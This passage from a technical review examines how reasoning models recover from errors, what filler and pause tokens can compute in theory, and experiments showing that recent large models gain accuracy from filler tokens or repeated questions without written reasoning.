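To find out what happens inside the models, the researchers paired runs on the same questions, one with correct reasoning and one with a planted error in the reasoning but a correct final answer. They averaged the activations in the final answers for each kind of run, then subtracted the average after correct reasoning from the average after wrong reasoning to get a steering vector they call the critique vector. The tokens it most promotes include "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly". Adding it to Qwen3-4B's activations raised accuracy on GSM8K with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also made all four models about 5% better at finding the faulty step in other solutions. The gains were usually small without planted errors. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 94.3%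 to 95.0%.

#### Correction or a fresh solution

The final answer about Janet's eggs is itself a short chain of thought, so the model may have solved the problem again from the start without detecting a mistake. This would be a simpler explanation than hidden self-correction. Phan and colleagues varied the set-up to test this explanation and to rule out memorised answers. The table shows how often a right answer followed wrong reasoning on GSM8K problems.

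| Set-up | R1-Distill 8B | R1-Distill 14B | R1-Distill 32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 20.1% |
| Newly written problems | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 48.7% |
| Question hidden | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 12.1% |
| Answer must start "Based on my thinking above" | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% | 12.2% |
| Reasoning ends right after the error | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |

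The newly written problems make memorisation unlikely. Hiding the question was meant to stop the model from solving the problem afresh, but the faulty reasoning in the printed example still contains the 16 eggs, the 3, the 4 and the $2 price, which are enough to solve it again. The last row fits a fresh solution at least as well as correction, because recovery was most frequent when the model had almost no reasoning to review and worked the problem out in its answer.

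Most planted errors are in problems the model can solve, so a second attempt usually succeeds. Natural errors are concentrated in problems it finds hard, where a second attempt and a search for the mistake are both likely to fail. So the rarity of natural recoveries also doesn't show which of the two the model uses to recover.

The best evidence for error detection is that the critique vector helps models find faults in other solutions, although it sometimes leads them to find faults in correct ones. The researchers also trained probes to distinguish recovered from unrecovered runs after planted errors. The probes scored 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they read activations from the final answer, and only recovered runs have a final answer that contradicts the reasoning, so the probes may be detecting this contradiction rather than the process that led to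 it. *AhaPro* uses a more suitable design. It starts from one point in a chain and separately varies whether the earlier reasoning stays in the context and whether the model searches independently for other answers.

### Adding "Wait"

Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) made models reconsider by blocking the marker that ends their reasoning and adding the word "Wait" in its place, so the reasoning continued. They reported that this improved accuracy.

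*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) helps explain why a single word can have such a large effect. The benchmark puts the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and defines the model's blind spot as the relative drop in accuracy when the mistake is its own. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the mistake is the user's and 28% when it is its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%, so these models often failed to fix mistakes in their own replies that they could fix in a user's message.

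Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart, R1. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The typical example in the usual instruction datasets contains no words like "Wait" or "However", while the typical example contains 30 in one large reasoning dataset and 170 in another. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

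Some of the blind spot may arise simply because the model can stop. A model whose reply already contains a complete wrong answer can end there, but it has to write something when the wrong answer is in the user's message. Adding "Wait" also removes the option of stopping. Natural mistakes were again much harder to catch. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

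#### Too much reconsidering

Adding "Wait" repeatedly eventually makes answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three R1-Distill models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

They suggest that extra thinking doesn't improve reasoning but makes the answers more varied. In their simplified model, answers are numbers scattered around a centre with variance σ², the best answer lies at distance d from that centre, and the reward for near misses has variance τ². The expected reward is

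1/√(2π(σ² + τ²)) × exp(−d² / (2(σ² + τ²)))

With d = 3 and τ² = 1, a variance of 1 gives an expected reward of 0.030, a variance of 8 gives 0.081, and a variance of 99 gives 0.038. Increasing the variance at first makes the model more likely to land near the right answer by chance, but a very large variance spreads its answers too thinly. If the answers were centred on the right one, more variance could only lower the expected reward.

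In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the answers became more varied as the researchers added "Wait". But this doesn't show that the variety caused the early gain, and a model that is already right 82% of the time has answers centred near the correct one on most questions. The curve could also come from the model fixing some wrong answers and spoiling some right ones. If each "Wait" fixed the same share c of wrong answers and spoiled the same share s of right ones on every question, accuracy would move steadily towards c/(c + s) and level off there. But accuracy can rise and then fall if the model fixes easy slips quickly and spoils right answers slowly.

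These small models were often more accurate when the researchers used the same number of tokens for several independent attempts and took the most common answer. With 16,000 tokens, this was up to 22% more accurate than extending a single chain so that the model could reconsider its answer.

### "Aha moments"

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 highlighted cases where a model in training wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach, which they called an "aha moment". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to identify such changes in over a million chains of thought. The changes were rare, and solutions containing them were usually wrong. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model changed approach in 2.65% of its solutions and got 14.4% of those right, compared with 32.7% of the others.

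Much of this gap arises because models change approach more often on hard problems. Comparing solutions to the same problem reduced the gap from 18 points to about 8. Even in that comparison, a model may change approach because an attempt is already failing, so changing could help some attempts succeed and still look harmful. The results for stronger models are less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 solved only about 54% of MATH-500 in this study, compared with 92% in Silver and colleagues' tests, so something in the set-up probably lowered its score.

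*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the mixed findings by distinguishing between expressing uncertainty, which gives the model new information to work with, and the correction that may follow. A model could write "wait" at the right moment and still be unable to fix the mistake.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also ran the Qwen model a second time on each problem with an added request to reconsider. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Merely sampling a second answer should produce about equal numbers of each, so the request did help. But the model fixed about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones. Accuracy rose because it had twice as many wrong answers to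 begin with. At the same rates, a model that was right 90% of the time would lose about 18 points, though a better model would presumably spoil fewer answers.

Models also corrected few of their errors on a more open-ended task, even when they were told which answers had failed. In *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025), eight models wrote trick questions for a psychological test, learned which ones had failed, analysed the failures and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but a blind second attempt at each failed question, with the same 23% chance of success, would have raised it to about 41%. In 81% of the failures that the researchers classified, the model repeated the same kind of mistake.

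### Backtracking without words

Error recovery can happen without text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so Cui and Ye could read off the answer it would have given after each one. They used 260 multiple-choice questions and 30 repetitions.

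When asked how to classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 32% of cases, it favoured one option for at least three repetitions and later settled on another. Of these switches, 52% ended at the right answer. The option it switched from was usually the wrong one closest in meaning to the question.

Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a switch, but the researchers didn't prevent any switches, so they can't say how much the switching helped. Their breakdown of abandoned options includes only wrong ones. Either the model never abandoned a right answer or the paper left those cases out, so it's hard to judge how much damage the switches did. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can revise a first guess through repeated computation alone. An ordinary Transformer has to generate tokens to repeat its computation in this way.

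### How much of the gain recovery explains

In mathematics, most of the gain from reasoning before answering is already present in the first answer, and revising that answer adds only a small part. Revision added 1.4 to 3.5 points in Kang and colleagues' study. In He and colleagues' study, erasing the whole chain of reasoning lowered models' scores by 52 to 82 points. The two studies used different models, and the drop from erasing a chain probably overstates the normal benefit of writing one, but neither seems likely to explain so large a difference.

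The proportion could differ outside mathematics. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 20.1% to 41.4%. The paper doesn't separate first answers from later revisions.

It is much less clear how much models gain by correcting mistakes before their first answer. The low recovery rates for natural errors come from mistakes that had already gone uncorrected for some time. The mistakes that Kang and colleagues studied had lasted until the first answer, those in Phan and colleagues' study until the end of the reasoning, and those in Tsui's until the end of the reply. These samples therefore exclude any slip that the model fixed in the next sentence. R1 recovered from most of the slips that Silver and colleagues planted, so early repairs may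 be common in strong reasoning models. Wang and Reid found that correct solutions contain more checking than wrong ones with the same plan, which is also consistent with this.

Even so, recovery can't explain why a model does better after writing "Tungsten is 74 and carbon is 6", where there is nothing to correct. To measure how much recovery helps in longer solutions, researchers would have to stop a model from revising anything before its first answer without otherwise changing how it reasons. Banning words like "wait" wouldn't be enough, because some of the corrections that Silver and colleagues saw were implicit.

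## Extra computation tokens in theory and after training

The added computation explanation, unlike context and error recovery, doesn't depend on what the model writes. A model updates a vector at every token position in every layer, so each extra token gives it another place to compute, even if the token is only a dot. If this accounted for the whole gain from a chain of thought, meaningless tokens could help as much as written reasoning.

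Theorists have worked out in some detail what extra token positions can and can't add to a model's computation. Experiments on whether trained models use these positions have given much less clear results.

### A wide task and a deep one

Suppose a model has to decide whether any three numbers in the list 3, 4, 8, 9 add up to zero modulo 10, meaning that their sum ends in 0. The list has six pairs, so we can place six dots after it and assign one pair to each dot. The first layer adds each pair at its dot. For 3 and 8, the sum is 11, which is 1 modulo 10. The second layer checks at each dot whether another number in the list brings the sum to zero modulo 10, as 9 does for 3 and 8. The third layer combines the results from all the dots at the answer position, and the model outputs "yes" if there is a match at any of them.

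The computation at each dot doesn't depend on the result at any other dot. A list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, but three layers are still enough if there is a dot for each pair. Filler adds width because the model computes at more positions in parallel, through the same number of layers.

Suppose the model has to follow a series of shuffles. Five objects start in the order ABCDE. The first shuffle swaps the first two objects, the second moves the last object to the front, and the third swaps the second and fifth. The order becomes BACDE, then EBACD, then EDACB. If the model writes down each new order, it only has to apply one shuffle at a time to the line it has just written, so it can follow a series of any length. Dots don't help in this way, because the model can't feed the result it computes at a dot into the first layer at the next position.

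As a shortcut, a model could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, because two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle. This would turn 1,024 shuffles into 512, then 256, and so on until one is left. It takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps, and the work within each round can run in parallel. But each doubling of the series adds a round while the number of layers stays the same, so a long enough series needs more layers than the model has, however many dots there are.

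### Circuits of fixed depth

To turn this into a theorem, researchers ask which problems a Transformer could solve for every input length n if they were free to choose its weights. They compare it with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates that have to wait for one another. Four classes of problems matter here:

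- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.
- TC⁰ is the same, but the circuits can also use threshold gates, which check whether more than a certain number of their inputs are on.
- NC¹ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with two-input gates if the depth may grow in proportion to log n. That is enough for combining shuffles in pairs.
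- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even if every step has to wait for the last.

Each class includes the one before it. The zero-sum task is in AC⁰, since a circuit can check all the triples at once. Parity, the question of whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers without generating reasoning tokens first. They showed that a fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can do everything such a Transformer does. They assumed logarithmic precision, which means the number of bits in each stored value can grow with the logarithm of the input length, to about 20 for a million tokens.

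*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) points out that the same argument applies to filler tokens. If a circuit of size n² can simulate the model on an input of length n, then adding n³ dots raises the circuit size to roughly n⁶, which is still polynomial, and leaves the depth unchanged. A polynomial number of dots therefore can't enable a Transformer to solve problems outside TC⁰.

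### What filler adds below the ceiling

Dots may still let a model solve more problems in TC⁰. Attention compares positions in pairs, so without extra tokens a layer can make only about n² comparisons in parallel on an input of n tokens, and some problems in TC⁰ seem to need more.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that fixed-depth Transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ when given a polynomial number of blank tokens. They first write the problem as a logical formula. For the zero-sum task, the formula is "there are positions i, j and k such that the numbers there sum to zero". Each blank token stands for one choice of i, j and k, so a formula with three variables needs n³ tokens for an input of length n. Each layer then evaluates one more level of the formula at all the tokens at once.

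For 12 numbers, this general recipe uses 1,728 tokens, while the method with one dot per pair needs only 66 because attention finds the third number. A phrase such as "there is a position i" is a quantifier, and quantifier depth is the number of quantifiers nested inside one another. Pfau and colleagues expect filler tokens to help on problems with a quantifier depth greater than two, which an ordinary Transformer probably can't solve in one pass when the input is long.

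London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reach similar results by simulating a circuit directly in the Transformer. They assign one pause token, their name for filler, to each gate and each wire. One Transformer layer copies values onto the wires, and the next combines them at the gates. A 60-layer model could therefore run a circuit 30 layers deep, and more pause tokens would allow a wider circuit but not a deeper one.

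They also prove that pause tokens strictly increase the range of problems a Transformer can solve when precision is constant, meaning that the number of bits per value doesn't grow with the input. Without pause tokens, any such Transformer can be simulated by circuits whose size is bounded by some fixed power of the input length, and AC⁰ contains problems that need larger circuits. With enough pause tokens, the Transformer can solve those problems too.

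In this proof, the weights for different input lengths can be unrelated. The result is weaker if a simple procedure has to generate all the weights. It then applies to models with a given number of layers, and may need as many as 2^((log n)^c) pause tokens for some constant c. With c = 2 and an input of n = 1,024 tokens, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰.

Another of their results shows that width can't replace depth. For any number of layers, constant-precision Transformers with some larger number of layers can solve more problems, even if both models get any polynomial number of pause tokens. Unlike many limits in this field, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

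Such theorems can depend heavily on how researchers idealise a Transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal, for instance, assumed that attention reads only the highest-scoring positions, whereas real attention gives every position some weight. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that only precision and depth change what padded Transformers can solve. Both kinds of attention give the same result, provided that the sharpness of attention can depend on the input length n. The width of the vectors doesn't matter either, as long as each position can store at least about log n bits, and large models store far more than that.

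### What written steps add

Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that a long enough chain of thought lets Transformers solve problems outside TC⁰, if the usual conjectures hold. According to London and Kanade, Merrill and Sabharwal's other 2023 work and a paper by Li and colleagues together show that Transformers with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems in the complexity class P.

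A model can evaluate a circuit of 1,000 gates in a row, each of which needs the output of the gate before it, by writing each gate's value as a token and reading it back to work out the next. This takes 1,000 tokens and only a few layers. With London and Kanade's pause tokens, the same circuit would take 2,000 Transformer layers.

A third option is to run the same block of layers repeatedly, as in Huginn-0125, the model Cui and Ye studied. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, for an input of n tokens, repeating a block about log n times, with padding, gives exactly TC¹, which is like TC⁰ except that the depth can grow with log n. That depth is enough to follow shuffles. For an input of 1,024 tokens, it means about ten repetitions, multiplied by some constant.

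| What the Transformer may use | Precision | What it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Its own layers only | Constant | Part of AC⁰ |
| Its own layers only | Logarithmic | At most TC⁰ |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Constant | Exactly AC⁰ |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Logarithmic | Exactly TC⁰ |
| Filler, and about log n repetitions of a block | Logarithmic | Exactly TC¹ |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Constant or logarithmic | Exactly P |

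London and Kanade describe pause tokens as strictly less powerful than a chain of thought. At constant precision this is certain, because parity is in P but not in AC⁰. At logarithmic precision it depends on TC⁰ being smaller than P, which almost all theorists believe but no one has proved.

### The conjectures after 2026

The claim that dots can't help a model follow arbitrarily many shuffles depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that following shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If the two classes were equal, a Transformer with enough dots could follow any number of shuffles.

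In 2026, AI systems settled several famous questions about computation, but apparently not whether TC⁰ differs from NC¹. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results released by 7 October, lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. None of its titles indicates a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹.

In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that the proof doesn't give a way to separate the traditional complexity classes. The limit on shuffles therefore still seems conditional.

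*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) solves 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that sum to zero, in about n^1.9992 steps for n integers. This refutes the hypothesis that 3SUM needs essentially n² steps. The result slightly lowers the total work but has no bearing on whether that work can run in parallel, which is what matters for dots.

### Training a small model to use dots

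Pfau and colleagues provided the first clear example of a Transformer using meaningless tokens to solve a problem it otherwise failed to learn. They used a four-layer model with 34 million parameters and a harder version of the zero-sum task. Each item in the list was a group of digits, such as 483, and three items matched only if their digits summed to zero modulo 10 in every position.

For some models, half the training examples had dots between the question and the answer, and the other half had a written chain that gave the sum of every pair of items in a fixed order. Other models learned to answer immediately and went through the 10 million training examples 25 times instead of five.

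Models with dots and models without them both learned the task when lists had six three-digit items. With 12 items, the models with dots were 100% accurate and the models without them reached 66%, which was close to chance. With only eight items, a gap appeared once each item had six or more digits.

To test whether the model used the dots to compute its answer, the researchers took a model trained with 184 dots, froze all but its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer using fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. An efficient method would need only about half of the dots, since the researchers had provided nearly two for each pair. A control model, trained on a version of the task easy enough to solve without dots, was 100% accurate with 2% of them.

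#### A key at the end

Filler can also help by giving the model positions that come after information it needs. In another task, models had to count the pairs of items that summed to zero, but the researchers had shifted all the digits in one of ten ways, and the last token of the question identified the shift. The models couldn't undo the shift at the items' own positions, because that later token wasn't accessible there.

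The filler here was again the shifted list, with dots between the items. Models with this filler reached 93.6%, compared with 95.1% for models that wrote out the original digits and 78.7% for models that answered immediately. These figures are the best of five runs, which varied considerably. The set-up resembles a long document followed by a question. In both, the model is told what to look for only at the end.

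#### Dense supervision

The models didn't learn to use dots on their own. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on questions with dots and answers, using lists of 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs. The models learned to use the dots when training also included written chains, because these listed every pairwise sum and so provided what the researchers call dense supervision, showing the model what to compute at each position.

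The researchers also trained models on chains that went through the triples one by one and checked the second digit only if the first digits summed to zero. In eight of nine runs, the model failed to learn to use dots. The model from the ninth run scored 93.0% with a tenth of its dots, so it probably made little use of them. Steps in people's written reasoning usually depend on earlier results in this way, which makes it poor training for parallel computation.

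These experiments show that a Transformer can learn to compute over meaningless tokens, at least when it receives the items as specially encoded vectors with extra information about their positions. They are weaker evidence about what Transformers can express. A theoretical estimate that Pfau and colleagues cite implies that a model with 10 million parameters could solve lists of up to 10,000 items without filler. They reject the estimate as unrealistically loose, and it may well be, but that leaves no theoretical reason for the larger model to fail at 12 items. Perhaps suitable weights exist and training didn't find them, in which case the dots made an already solvable task easier to learn.

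Valmeekam and colleagues trained maze-solving models on logs that belonged to other mazes. The logs gave no indication of what to compute at each position, but these models still did far better than models trained on paths alone. If the logs worked as filler, then learning to use filler can be much easier than it was in Pfau and colleagues' task. But the logs may have helped in some other way.

### Pause tokens in pretraining

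Researchers had tried adding blank tokens to natural-language models before this. London and Kanade describe an early attempt by Burtsev and colleagues, who put "memory" tokens at the start of the input and got only marginal gains.

Goyal and colleagues had more success in 2023. They included pause tokens in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They then had the model process up to 50 of these tokens before it answered. This improved its scores on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The gains appeared mainly when the model was trained with pause tokens in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Adding them only in fine-tuning improved scores much less reliably.

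This result fits Pfau and colleagues' finding that a model has to learn to use such positions, though the model here apparently didn't need to be told what to compute there. But nobody knows of a simple parallel method for everyday reasoning questions, so better scores don't show what the model computed during the pauses.

London and Kanade later trained two-layer Transformers to compute parity, a task with a known structure. The models learned it with pause tokens but appeared unable to learn it without them. As with the 12-item lists, failing to learn a task doesn't prove that no suitable weights exist.

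These studies used models that were small or early by current standards. They show what training can teach, but not how much today's models gain from filler tokens.

### Depth without words

Filler tokens keep the extra positions of a chain of thought but remove the written results. By contrast, Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the words but keeps a path from the last layer back to the first. Instead of choosing a token, the model uses the vector from its last layer as the next input.

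If a model finds tungsten's atomic number at layer 40, Coconut can return that information to layer 1 as a vector, without writing "74". Twenty such steps add as much serial depth as 20 written tokens. The vector can also hold much more information than a token, such as several possible answers. For the shuffles, it could carry the current order of the objects from one step to the next.

Coconut's extra depth makes it slower, because each step has to wait for the previous one. The model also needs training to use its own vectors as input, and the intermediate steps produce no readable text.

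A related method suggests that real models do lose something because late layers can't pass results back. Ye and colleagues developed ReFlux, which leaves a trained model's weights unchanged and adds a small router. The router decides which results from deeper layers to write into earlier ones. What it writes is the difference between the vectors at a deep layer s and an earlier layer d:

Δ = z_s − z_d

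This is everything the layers in between have added. In one version, the model processes the same token again with these results available. In a "streaming" version, it passes them to later tokens, which increases generation time by only 2% to 8%.

The version that processes each token again raised average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks by 2.1 to 2.3 points, and by 4.7 points on questions that require linking several facts. Streaming kept most of the improvement. One would expect larger gains on linked facts if the problem is that a late result can't feed a further lookup.

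Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, also depended on what was written back. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it was 23.69 normally, 21.86 when Δ was written back, and a slightly worse 23.90 when the earlier layer's own vector was written back. The benefit therefore came from the deeper results rather than the intervention itself, and dots can't provide it.

### Why possible doesn't mean actual

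The theorems about padding prove only that suitable weights exist. Training can easily miss them, as it did in Pfau and colleagues' failed runs, even on a task designed for the purpose.

The constructions also assign each blank token a specific part of the computation. In London and Kanade's Transformer, position information that describes the entire circuit identifies the gate or wire each token represents. A deployed model has only general-purpose position information to distinguish otherwise identical dots, so it would have to determine how to divide a new problem among them.

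The theory and the experiments also differ in the number of extra tokens. For a question of 100 tokens, the general recipe needs 10,000 blanks for a formula with two variables and a million for one with three. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 only 50. A problem with a convenient structure may need far fewer blanks than the recipe uses, but the theorems don't guarantee that any particular small number is enough.

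The limits also describe only what happens as inputs grow without end, while a real model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length. Combining 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes ten rounds, which might fit into 60 layers. If a large model starts making mistakes after 20 shuffles, it probably hasn't learned to combine them in pairs, and the TC⁰ limit isn't the reason. Similarly, if dots help with a problem that looks serial, they haven't added serial steps. The model may be doing more of the work in parallel, or finishing an early part in time for later layers to use it.

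The result about P also does not guarantee that long chains of thought succeed, because it assumes that every written step is right. Even rare errors add up over a long chain.

Pfau and colleagues expected language models to start using filler if ordinary text contained enough problems that a model can split into parallel parts, and if models could learn from that text how to split them. Their own experiments made the second condition look doubtful. Yet Brauer and colleagues found that counting tokens helped Kimi K2, even though they hadn't trained it to use them.

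## Filler tokens in large language models

Other models besides Kimi K2 also gain from filler without being trained to use it. The test for these gains has hardly changed since 2023. Researchers add the same sequence of filler tokens after every question, make the model answer immediately, and compare its score with the no-CoT baseline.

The difficult part of testing filler tokens is stopping the model from reasoning in words. Recent tests usually begin with five or ten solved examples, each with a question, filler and then an answer without any reasoning. In many tests, researchers also write "Answer:" for the model, so its next token has to begin the answer.

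### Null results in 2023

Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's reasoning with dots, adding five tokens at a time up to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought the model had written for the same question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight tasks and dropped slightly on two. The result is most informative for AQuA, because real reasoning had raised accuracy by less than five points on each of the other tasks.

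In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023), the models wrote the filler themselves, for example "a b c d e" before solving a math problem. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't benefit. GPT-4 improved strongly on some tasks, including GSM8K, but not on others. Sachan called the results unpolished, and readers proposed explanations other than added computation, including that such odd text might shift GPT-4 away from behavior it learned in fine-tuning.

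Pfau and colleagues warned in 2024 against assuming that larger models would fail as well.

### Gains without training

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found clear gains in several newer models. Opus 4.5 could answer 80% to 90% of the problems in some standard competition sets without a chain of thought. It did as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which suggests that it had memorised answers. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 fairly easy problems from less familiar sources, mostly American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. One is to find the number of ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs, which is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105.

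With ten solved examples and no filler, Opus 4.5 got 45.2% of these problems right. Counting to 30 after the problem raised this to 49.0%, and counting to 300 raised it to 51.0%. The improvement was consistent enough across problems that it is very unlikely to be chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). More filler made little difference, with 51.5% for counting to 1,000 and 50.2% for 3,000. Strings of dots and 300 words of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text worked about as well as numbers.

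The prompt included an explanation that the filler would give the model "extra space to process the problem". A reader wondered whether this explanation was causing the gain by suggesting that accuracy mattered. With filler, the model scored 50.4% without the explanation, and 51.1% with either the original wording or a version that called the numbers "distractor tokens". The gain therefore seems to come from the filler itself rather than from how the prompt describes it.

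#### Repeating the question

Opus 4.5 scored 51.2% when given the problem five times, which worked as well as counting. Repeats aren't strictly filler, because they carry information about the question, though they add no new facts. The model processes each token using only that token and the text before it, so a second copy lets it process the opening numbers with the whole question already in context.

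Greenblatt also tested nested arithmetic, with expressions of five to seven operations on numbers from −99 to 99. The table shows accuracy on 600 of these expressions, with no written reasoning in any condition.

| Model | Question once, no filler | With counting to 100 | Question ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Opus 4 | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
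| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

Repeats helped more models than counting did. GPT-5.2 gained eight points from repeats but showed no clear gain from filler. GPT-4, the exception in 2023, gained from neither, though this was a different task and Greenblatt supplied the filler. Gemini 3 Pro's 21-point loss may be due to how the test was scored. Users can't switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong, and some amounts of filler made such replies much more common.

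Greenblatt suggests that models start to benefit from repeats once they reach some level of ability, and that the benefit then stays roughly constant. The hardest problems a model can manage with repeats would take a strong high-school student about 1.3 times as long as the hardest it can manage without them. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain, so the ability had existed for well over a year before anyone reported it.

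The gains could still be limited to arithmetic, even though filler also helps on word problems where the calculation is the easy part for a person. That calculation may be the hard part for a model that can't write anything down.

### Chained facts

Greenblatt later tried filler on chained questions, in which each lookup depends on the one before. In one example, the model has to name the state flower of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union matches the age at which Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

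Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-step questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-step ones. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

These gains are larger than those on competition problems, even though filler can't add serial steps. Filler may help the model finish the early lookups in time for later layers to use them. The failure on four-step questions is consistent with a limit on depth that filler doesn't remove. Greenblatt thinks there is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned before answering and the service left that reasoning out of its replies, which would make Gemini's scores too high. This concern doesn't apply to Opus 4.

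The gain from repeating a question also depends on what else is in the prompt. With no solved examples, Opus 4.5's score on sums of two facts rose from 64.7% to 84.7% when the question appeared five times. Greenblatt noted that the repeats seemed to partly substitute for solved examples in this case. Extra text can therefore help by making the task clearer, as well as by adding token positions.

### Open-weights models

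Two papers from July 2026 extended these tests. Brauer and colleagues found that filler tokens greatly improved DeepSeek V3's performance on other tasks, although the model had shown no clear gain on Greenblatt's arithmetic. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", its accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 to 500 filler tokens. When the filler was numbers or letters, accuracy was about ten points lower if they were in scrambled order than if they were in the usual order.

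The largest gain was on systems of equations with invented variable names. A typical problem gives bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, along with some irrelevant variables, and the model has to find 2cad − 29. This takes four steps, from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and, on a slightly easier version, Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. Each step depends on the one before, but four steps could fit into a single pass through about 60 layers.

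By comparison, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points on sums of two atomic numbers. Adding counting tokens changed 135 of its 1,500 answers from wrong to right, so given the small net gain, roughly 80 others must have changed from right to wrong.

Filler tokens improved performance at naming a letter of a capital city or chemical element by nine points for DeepSeek V3 and six for Kimi K2. A Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters gained four points on this task and nothing on addition, so a large model doesn't necessarily benefit from filler.

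Filler tokens can also help models trained to reason. With written reasoning switched off, filler raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations. When instructed to produce the filler itself, the model did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler.

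### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) ran the widest comparison in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They tested 13 models on 1,000 four-digit multiplications and 1,000 nested arithmetic problems like Greenblatt's. The prompts included ten solved examples, and the filler was counting from 1 to 100. The table covers eight of the models.

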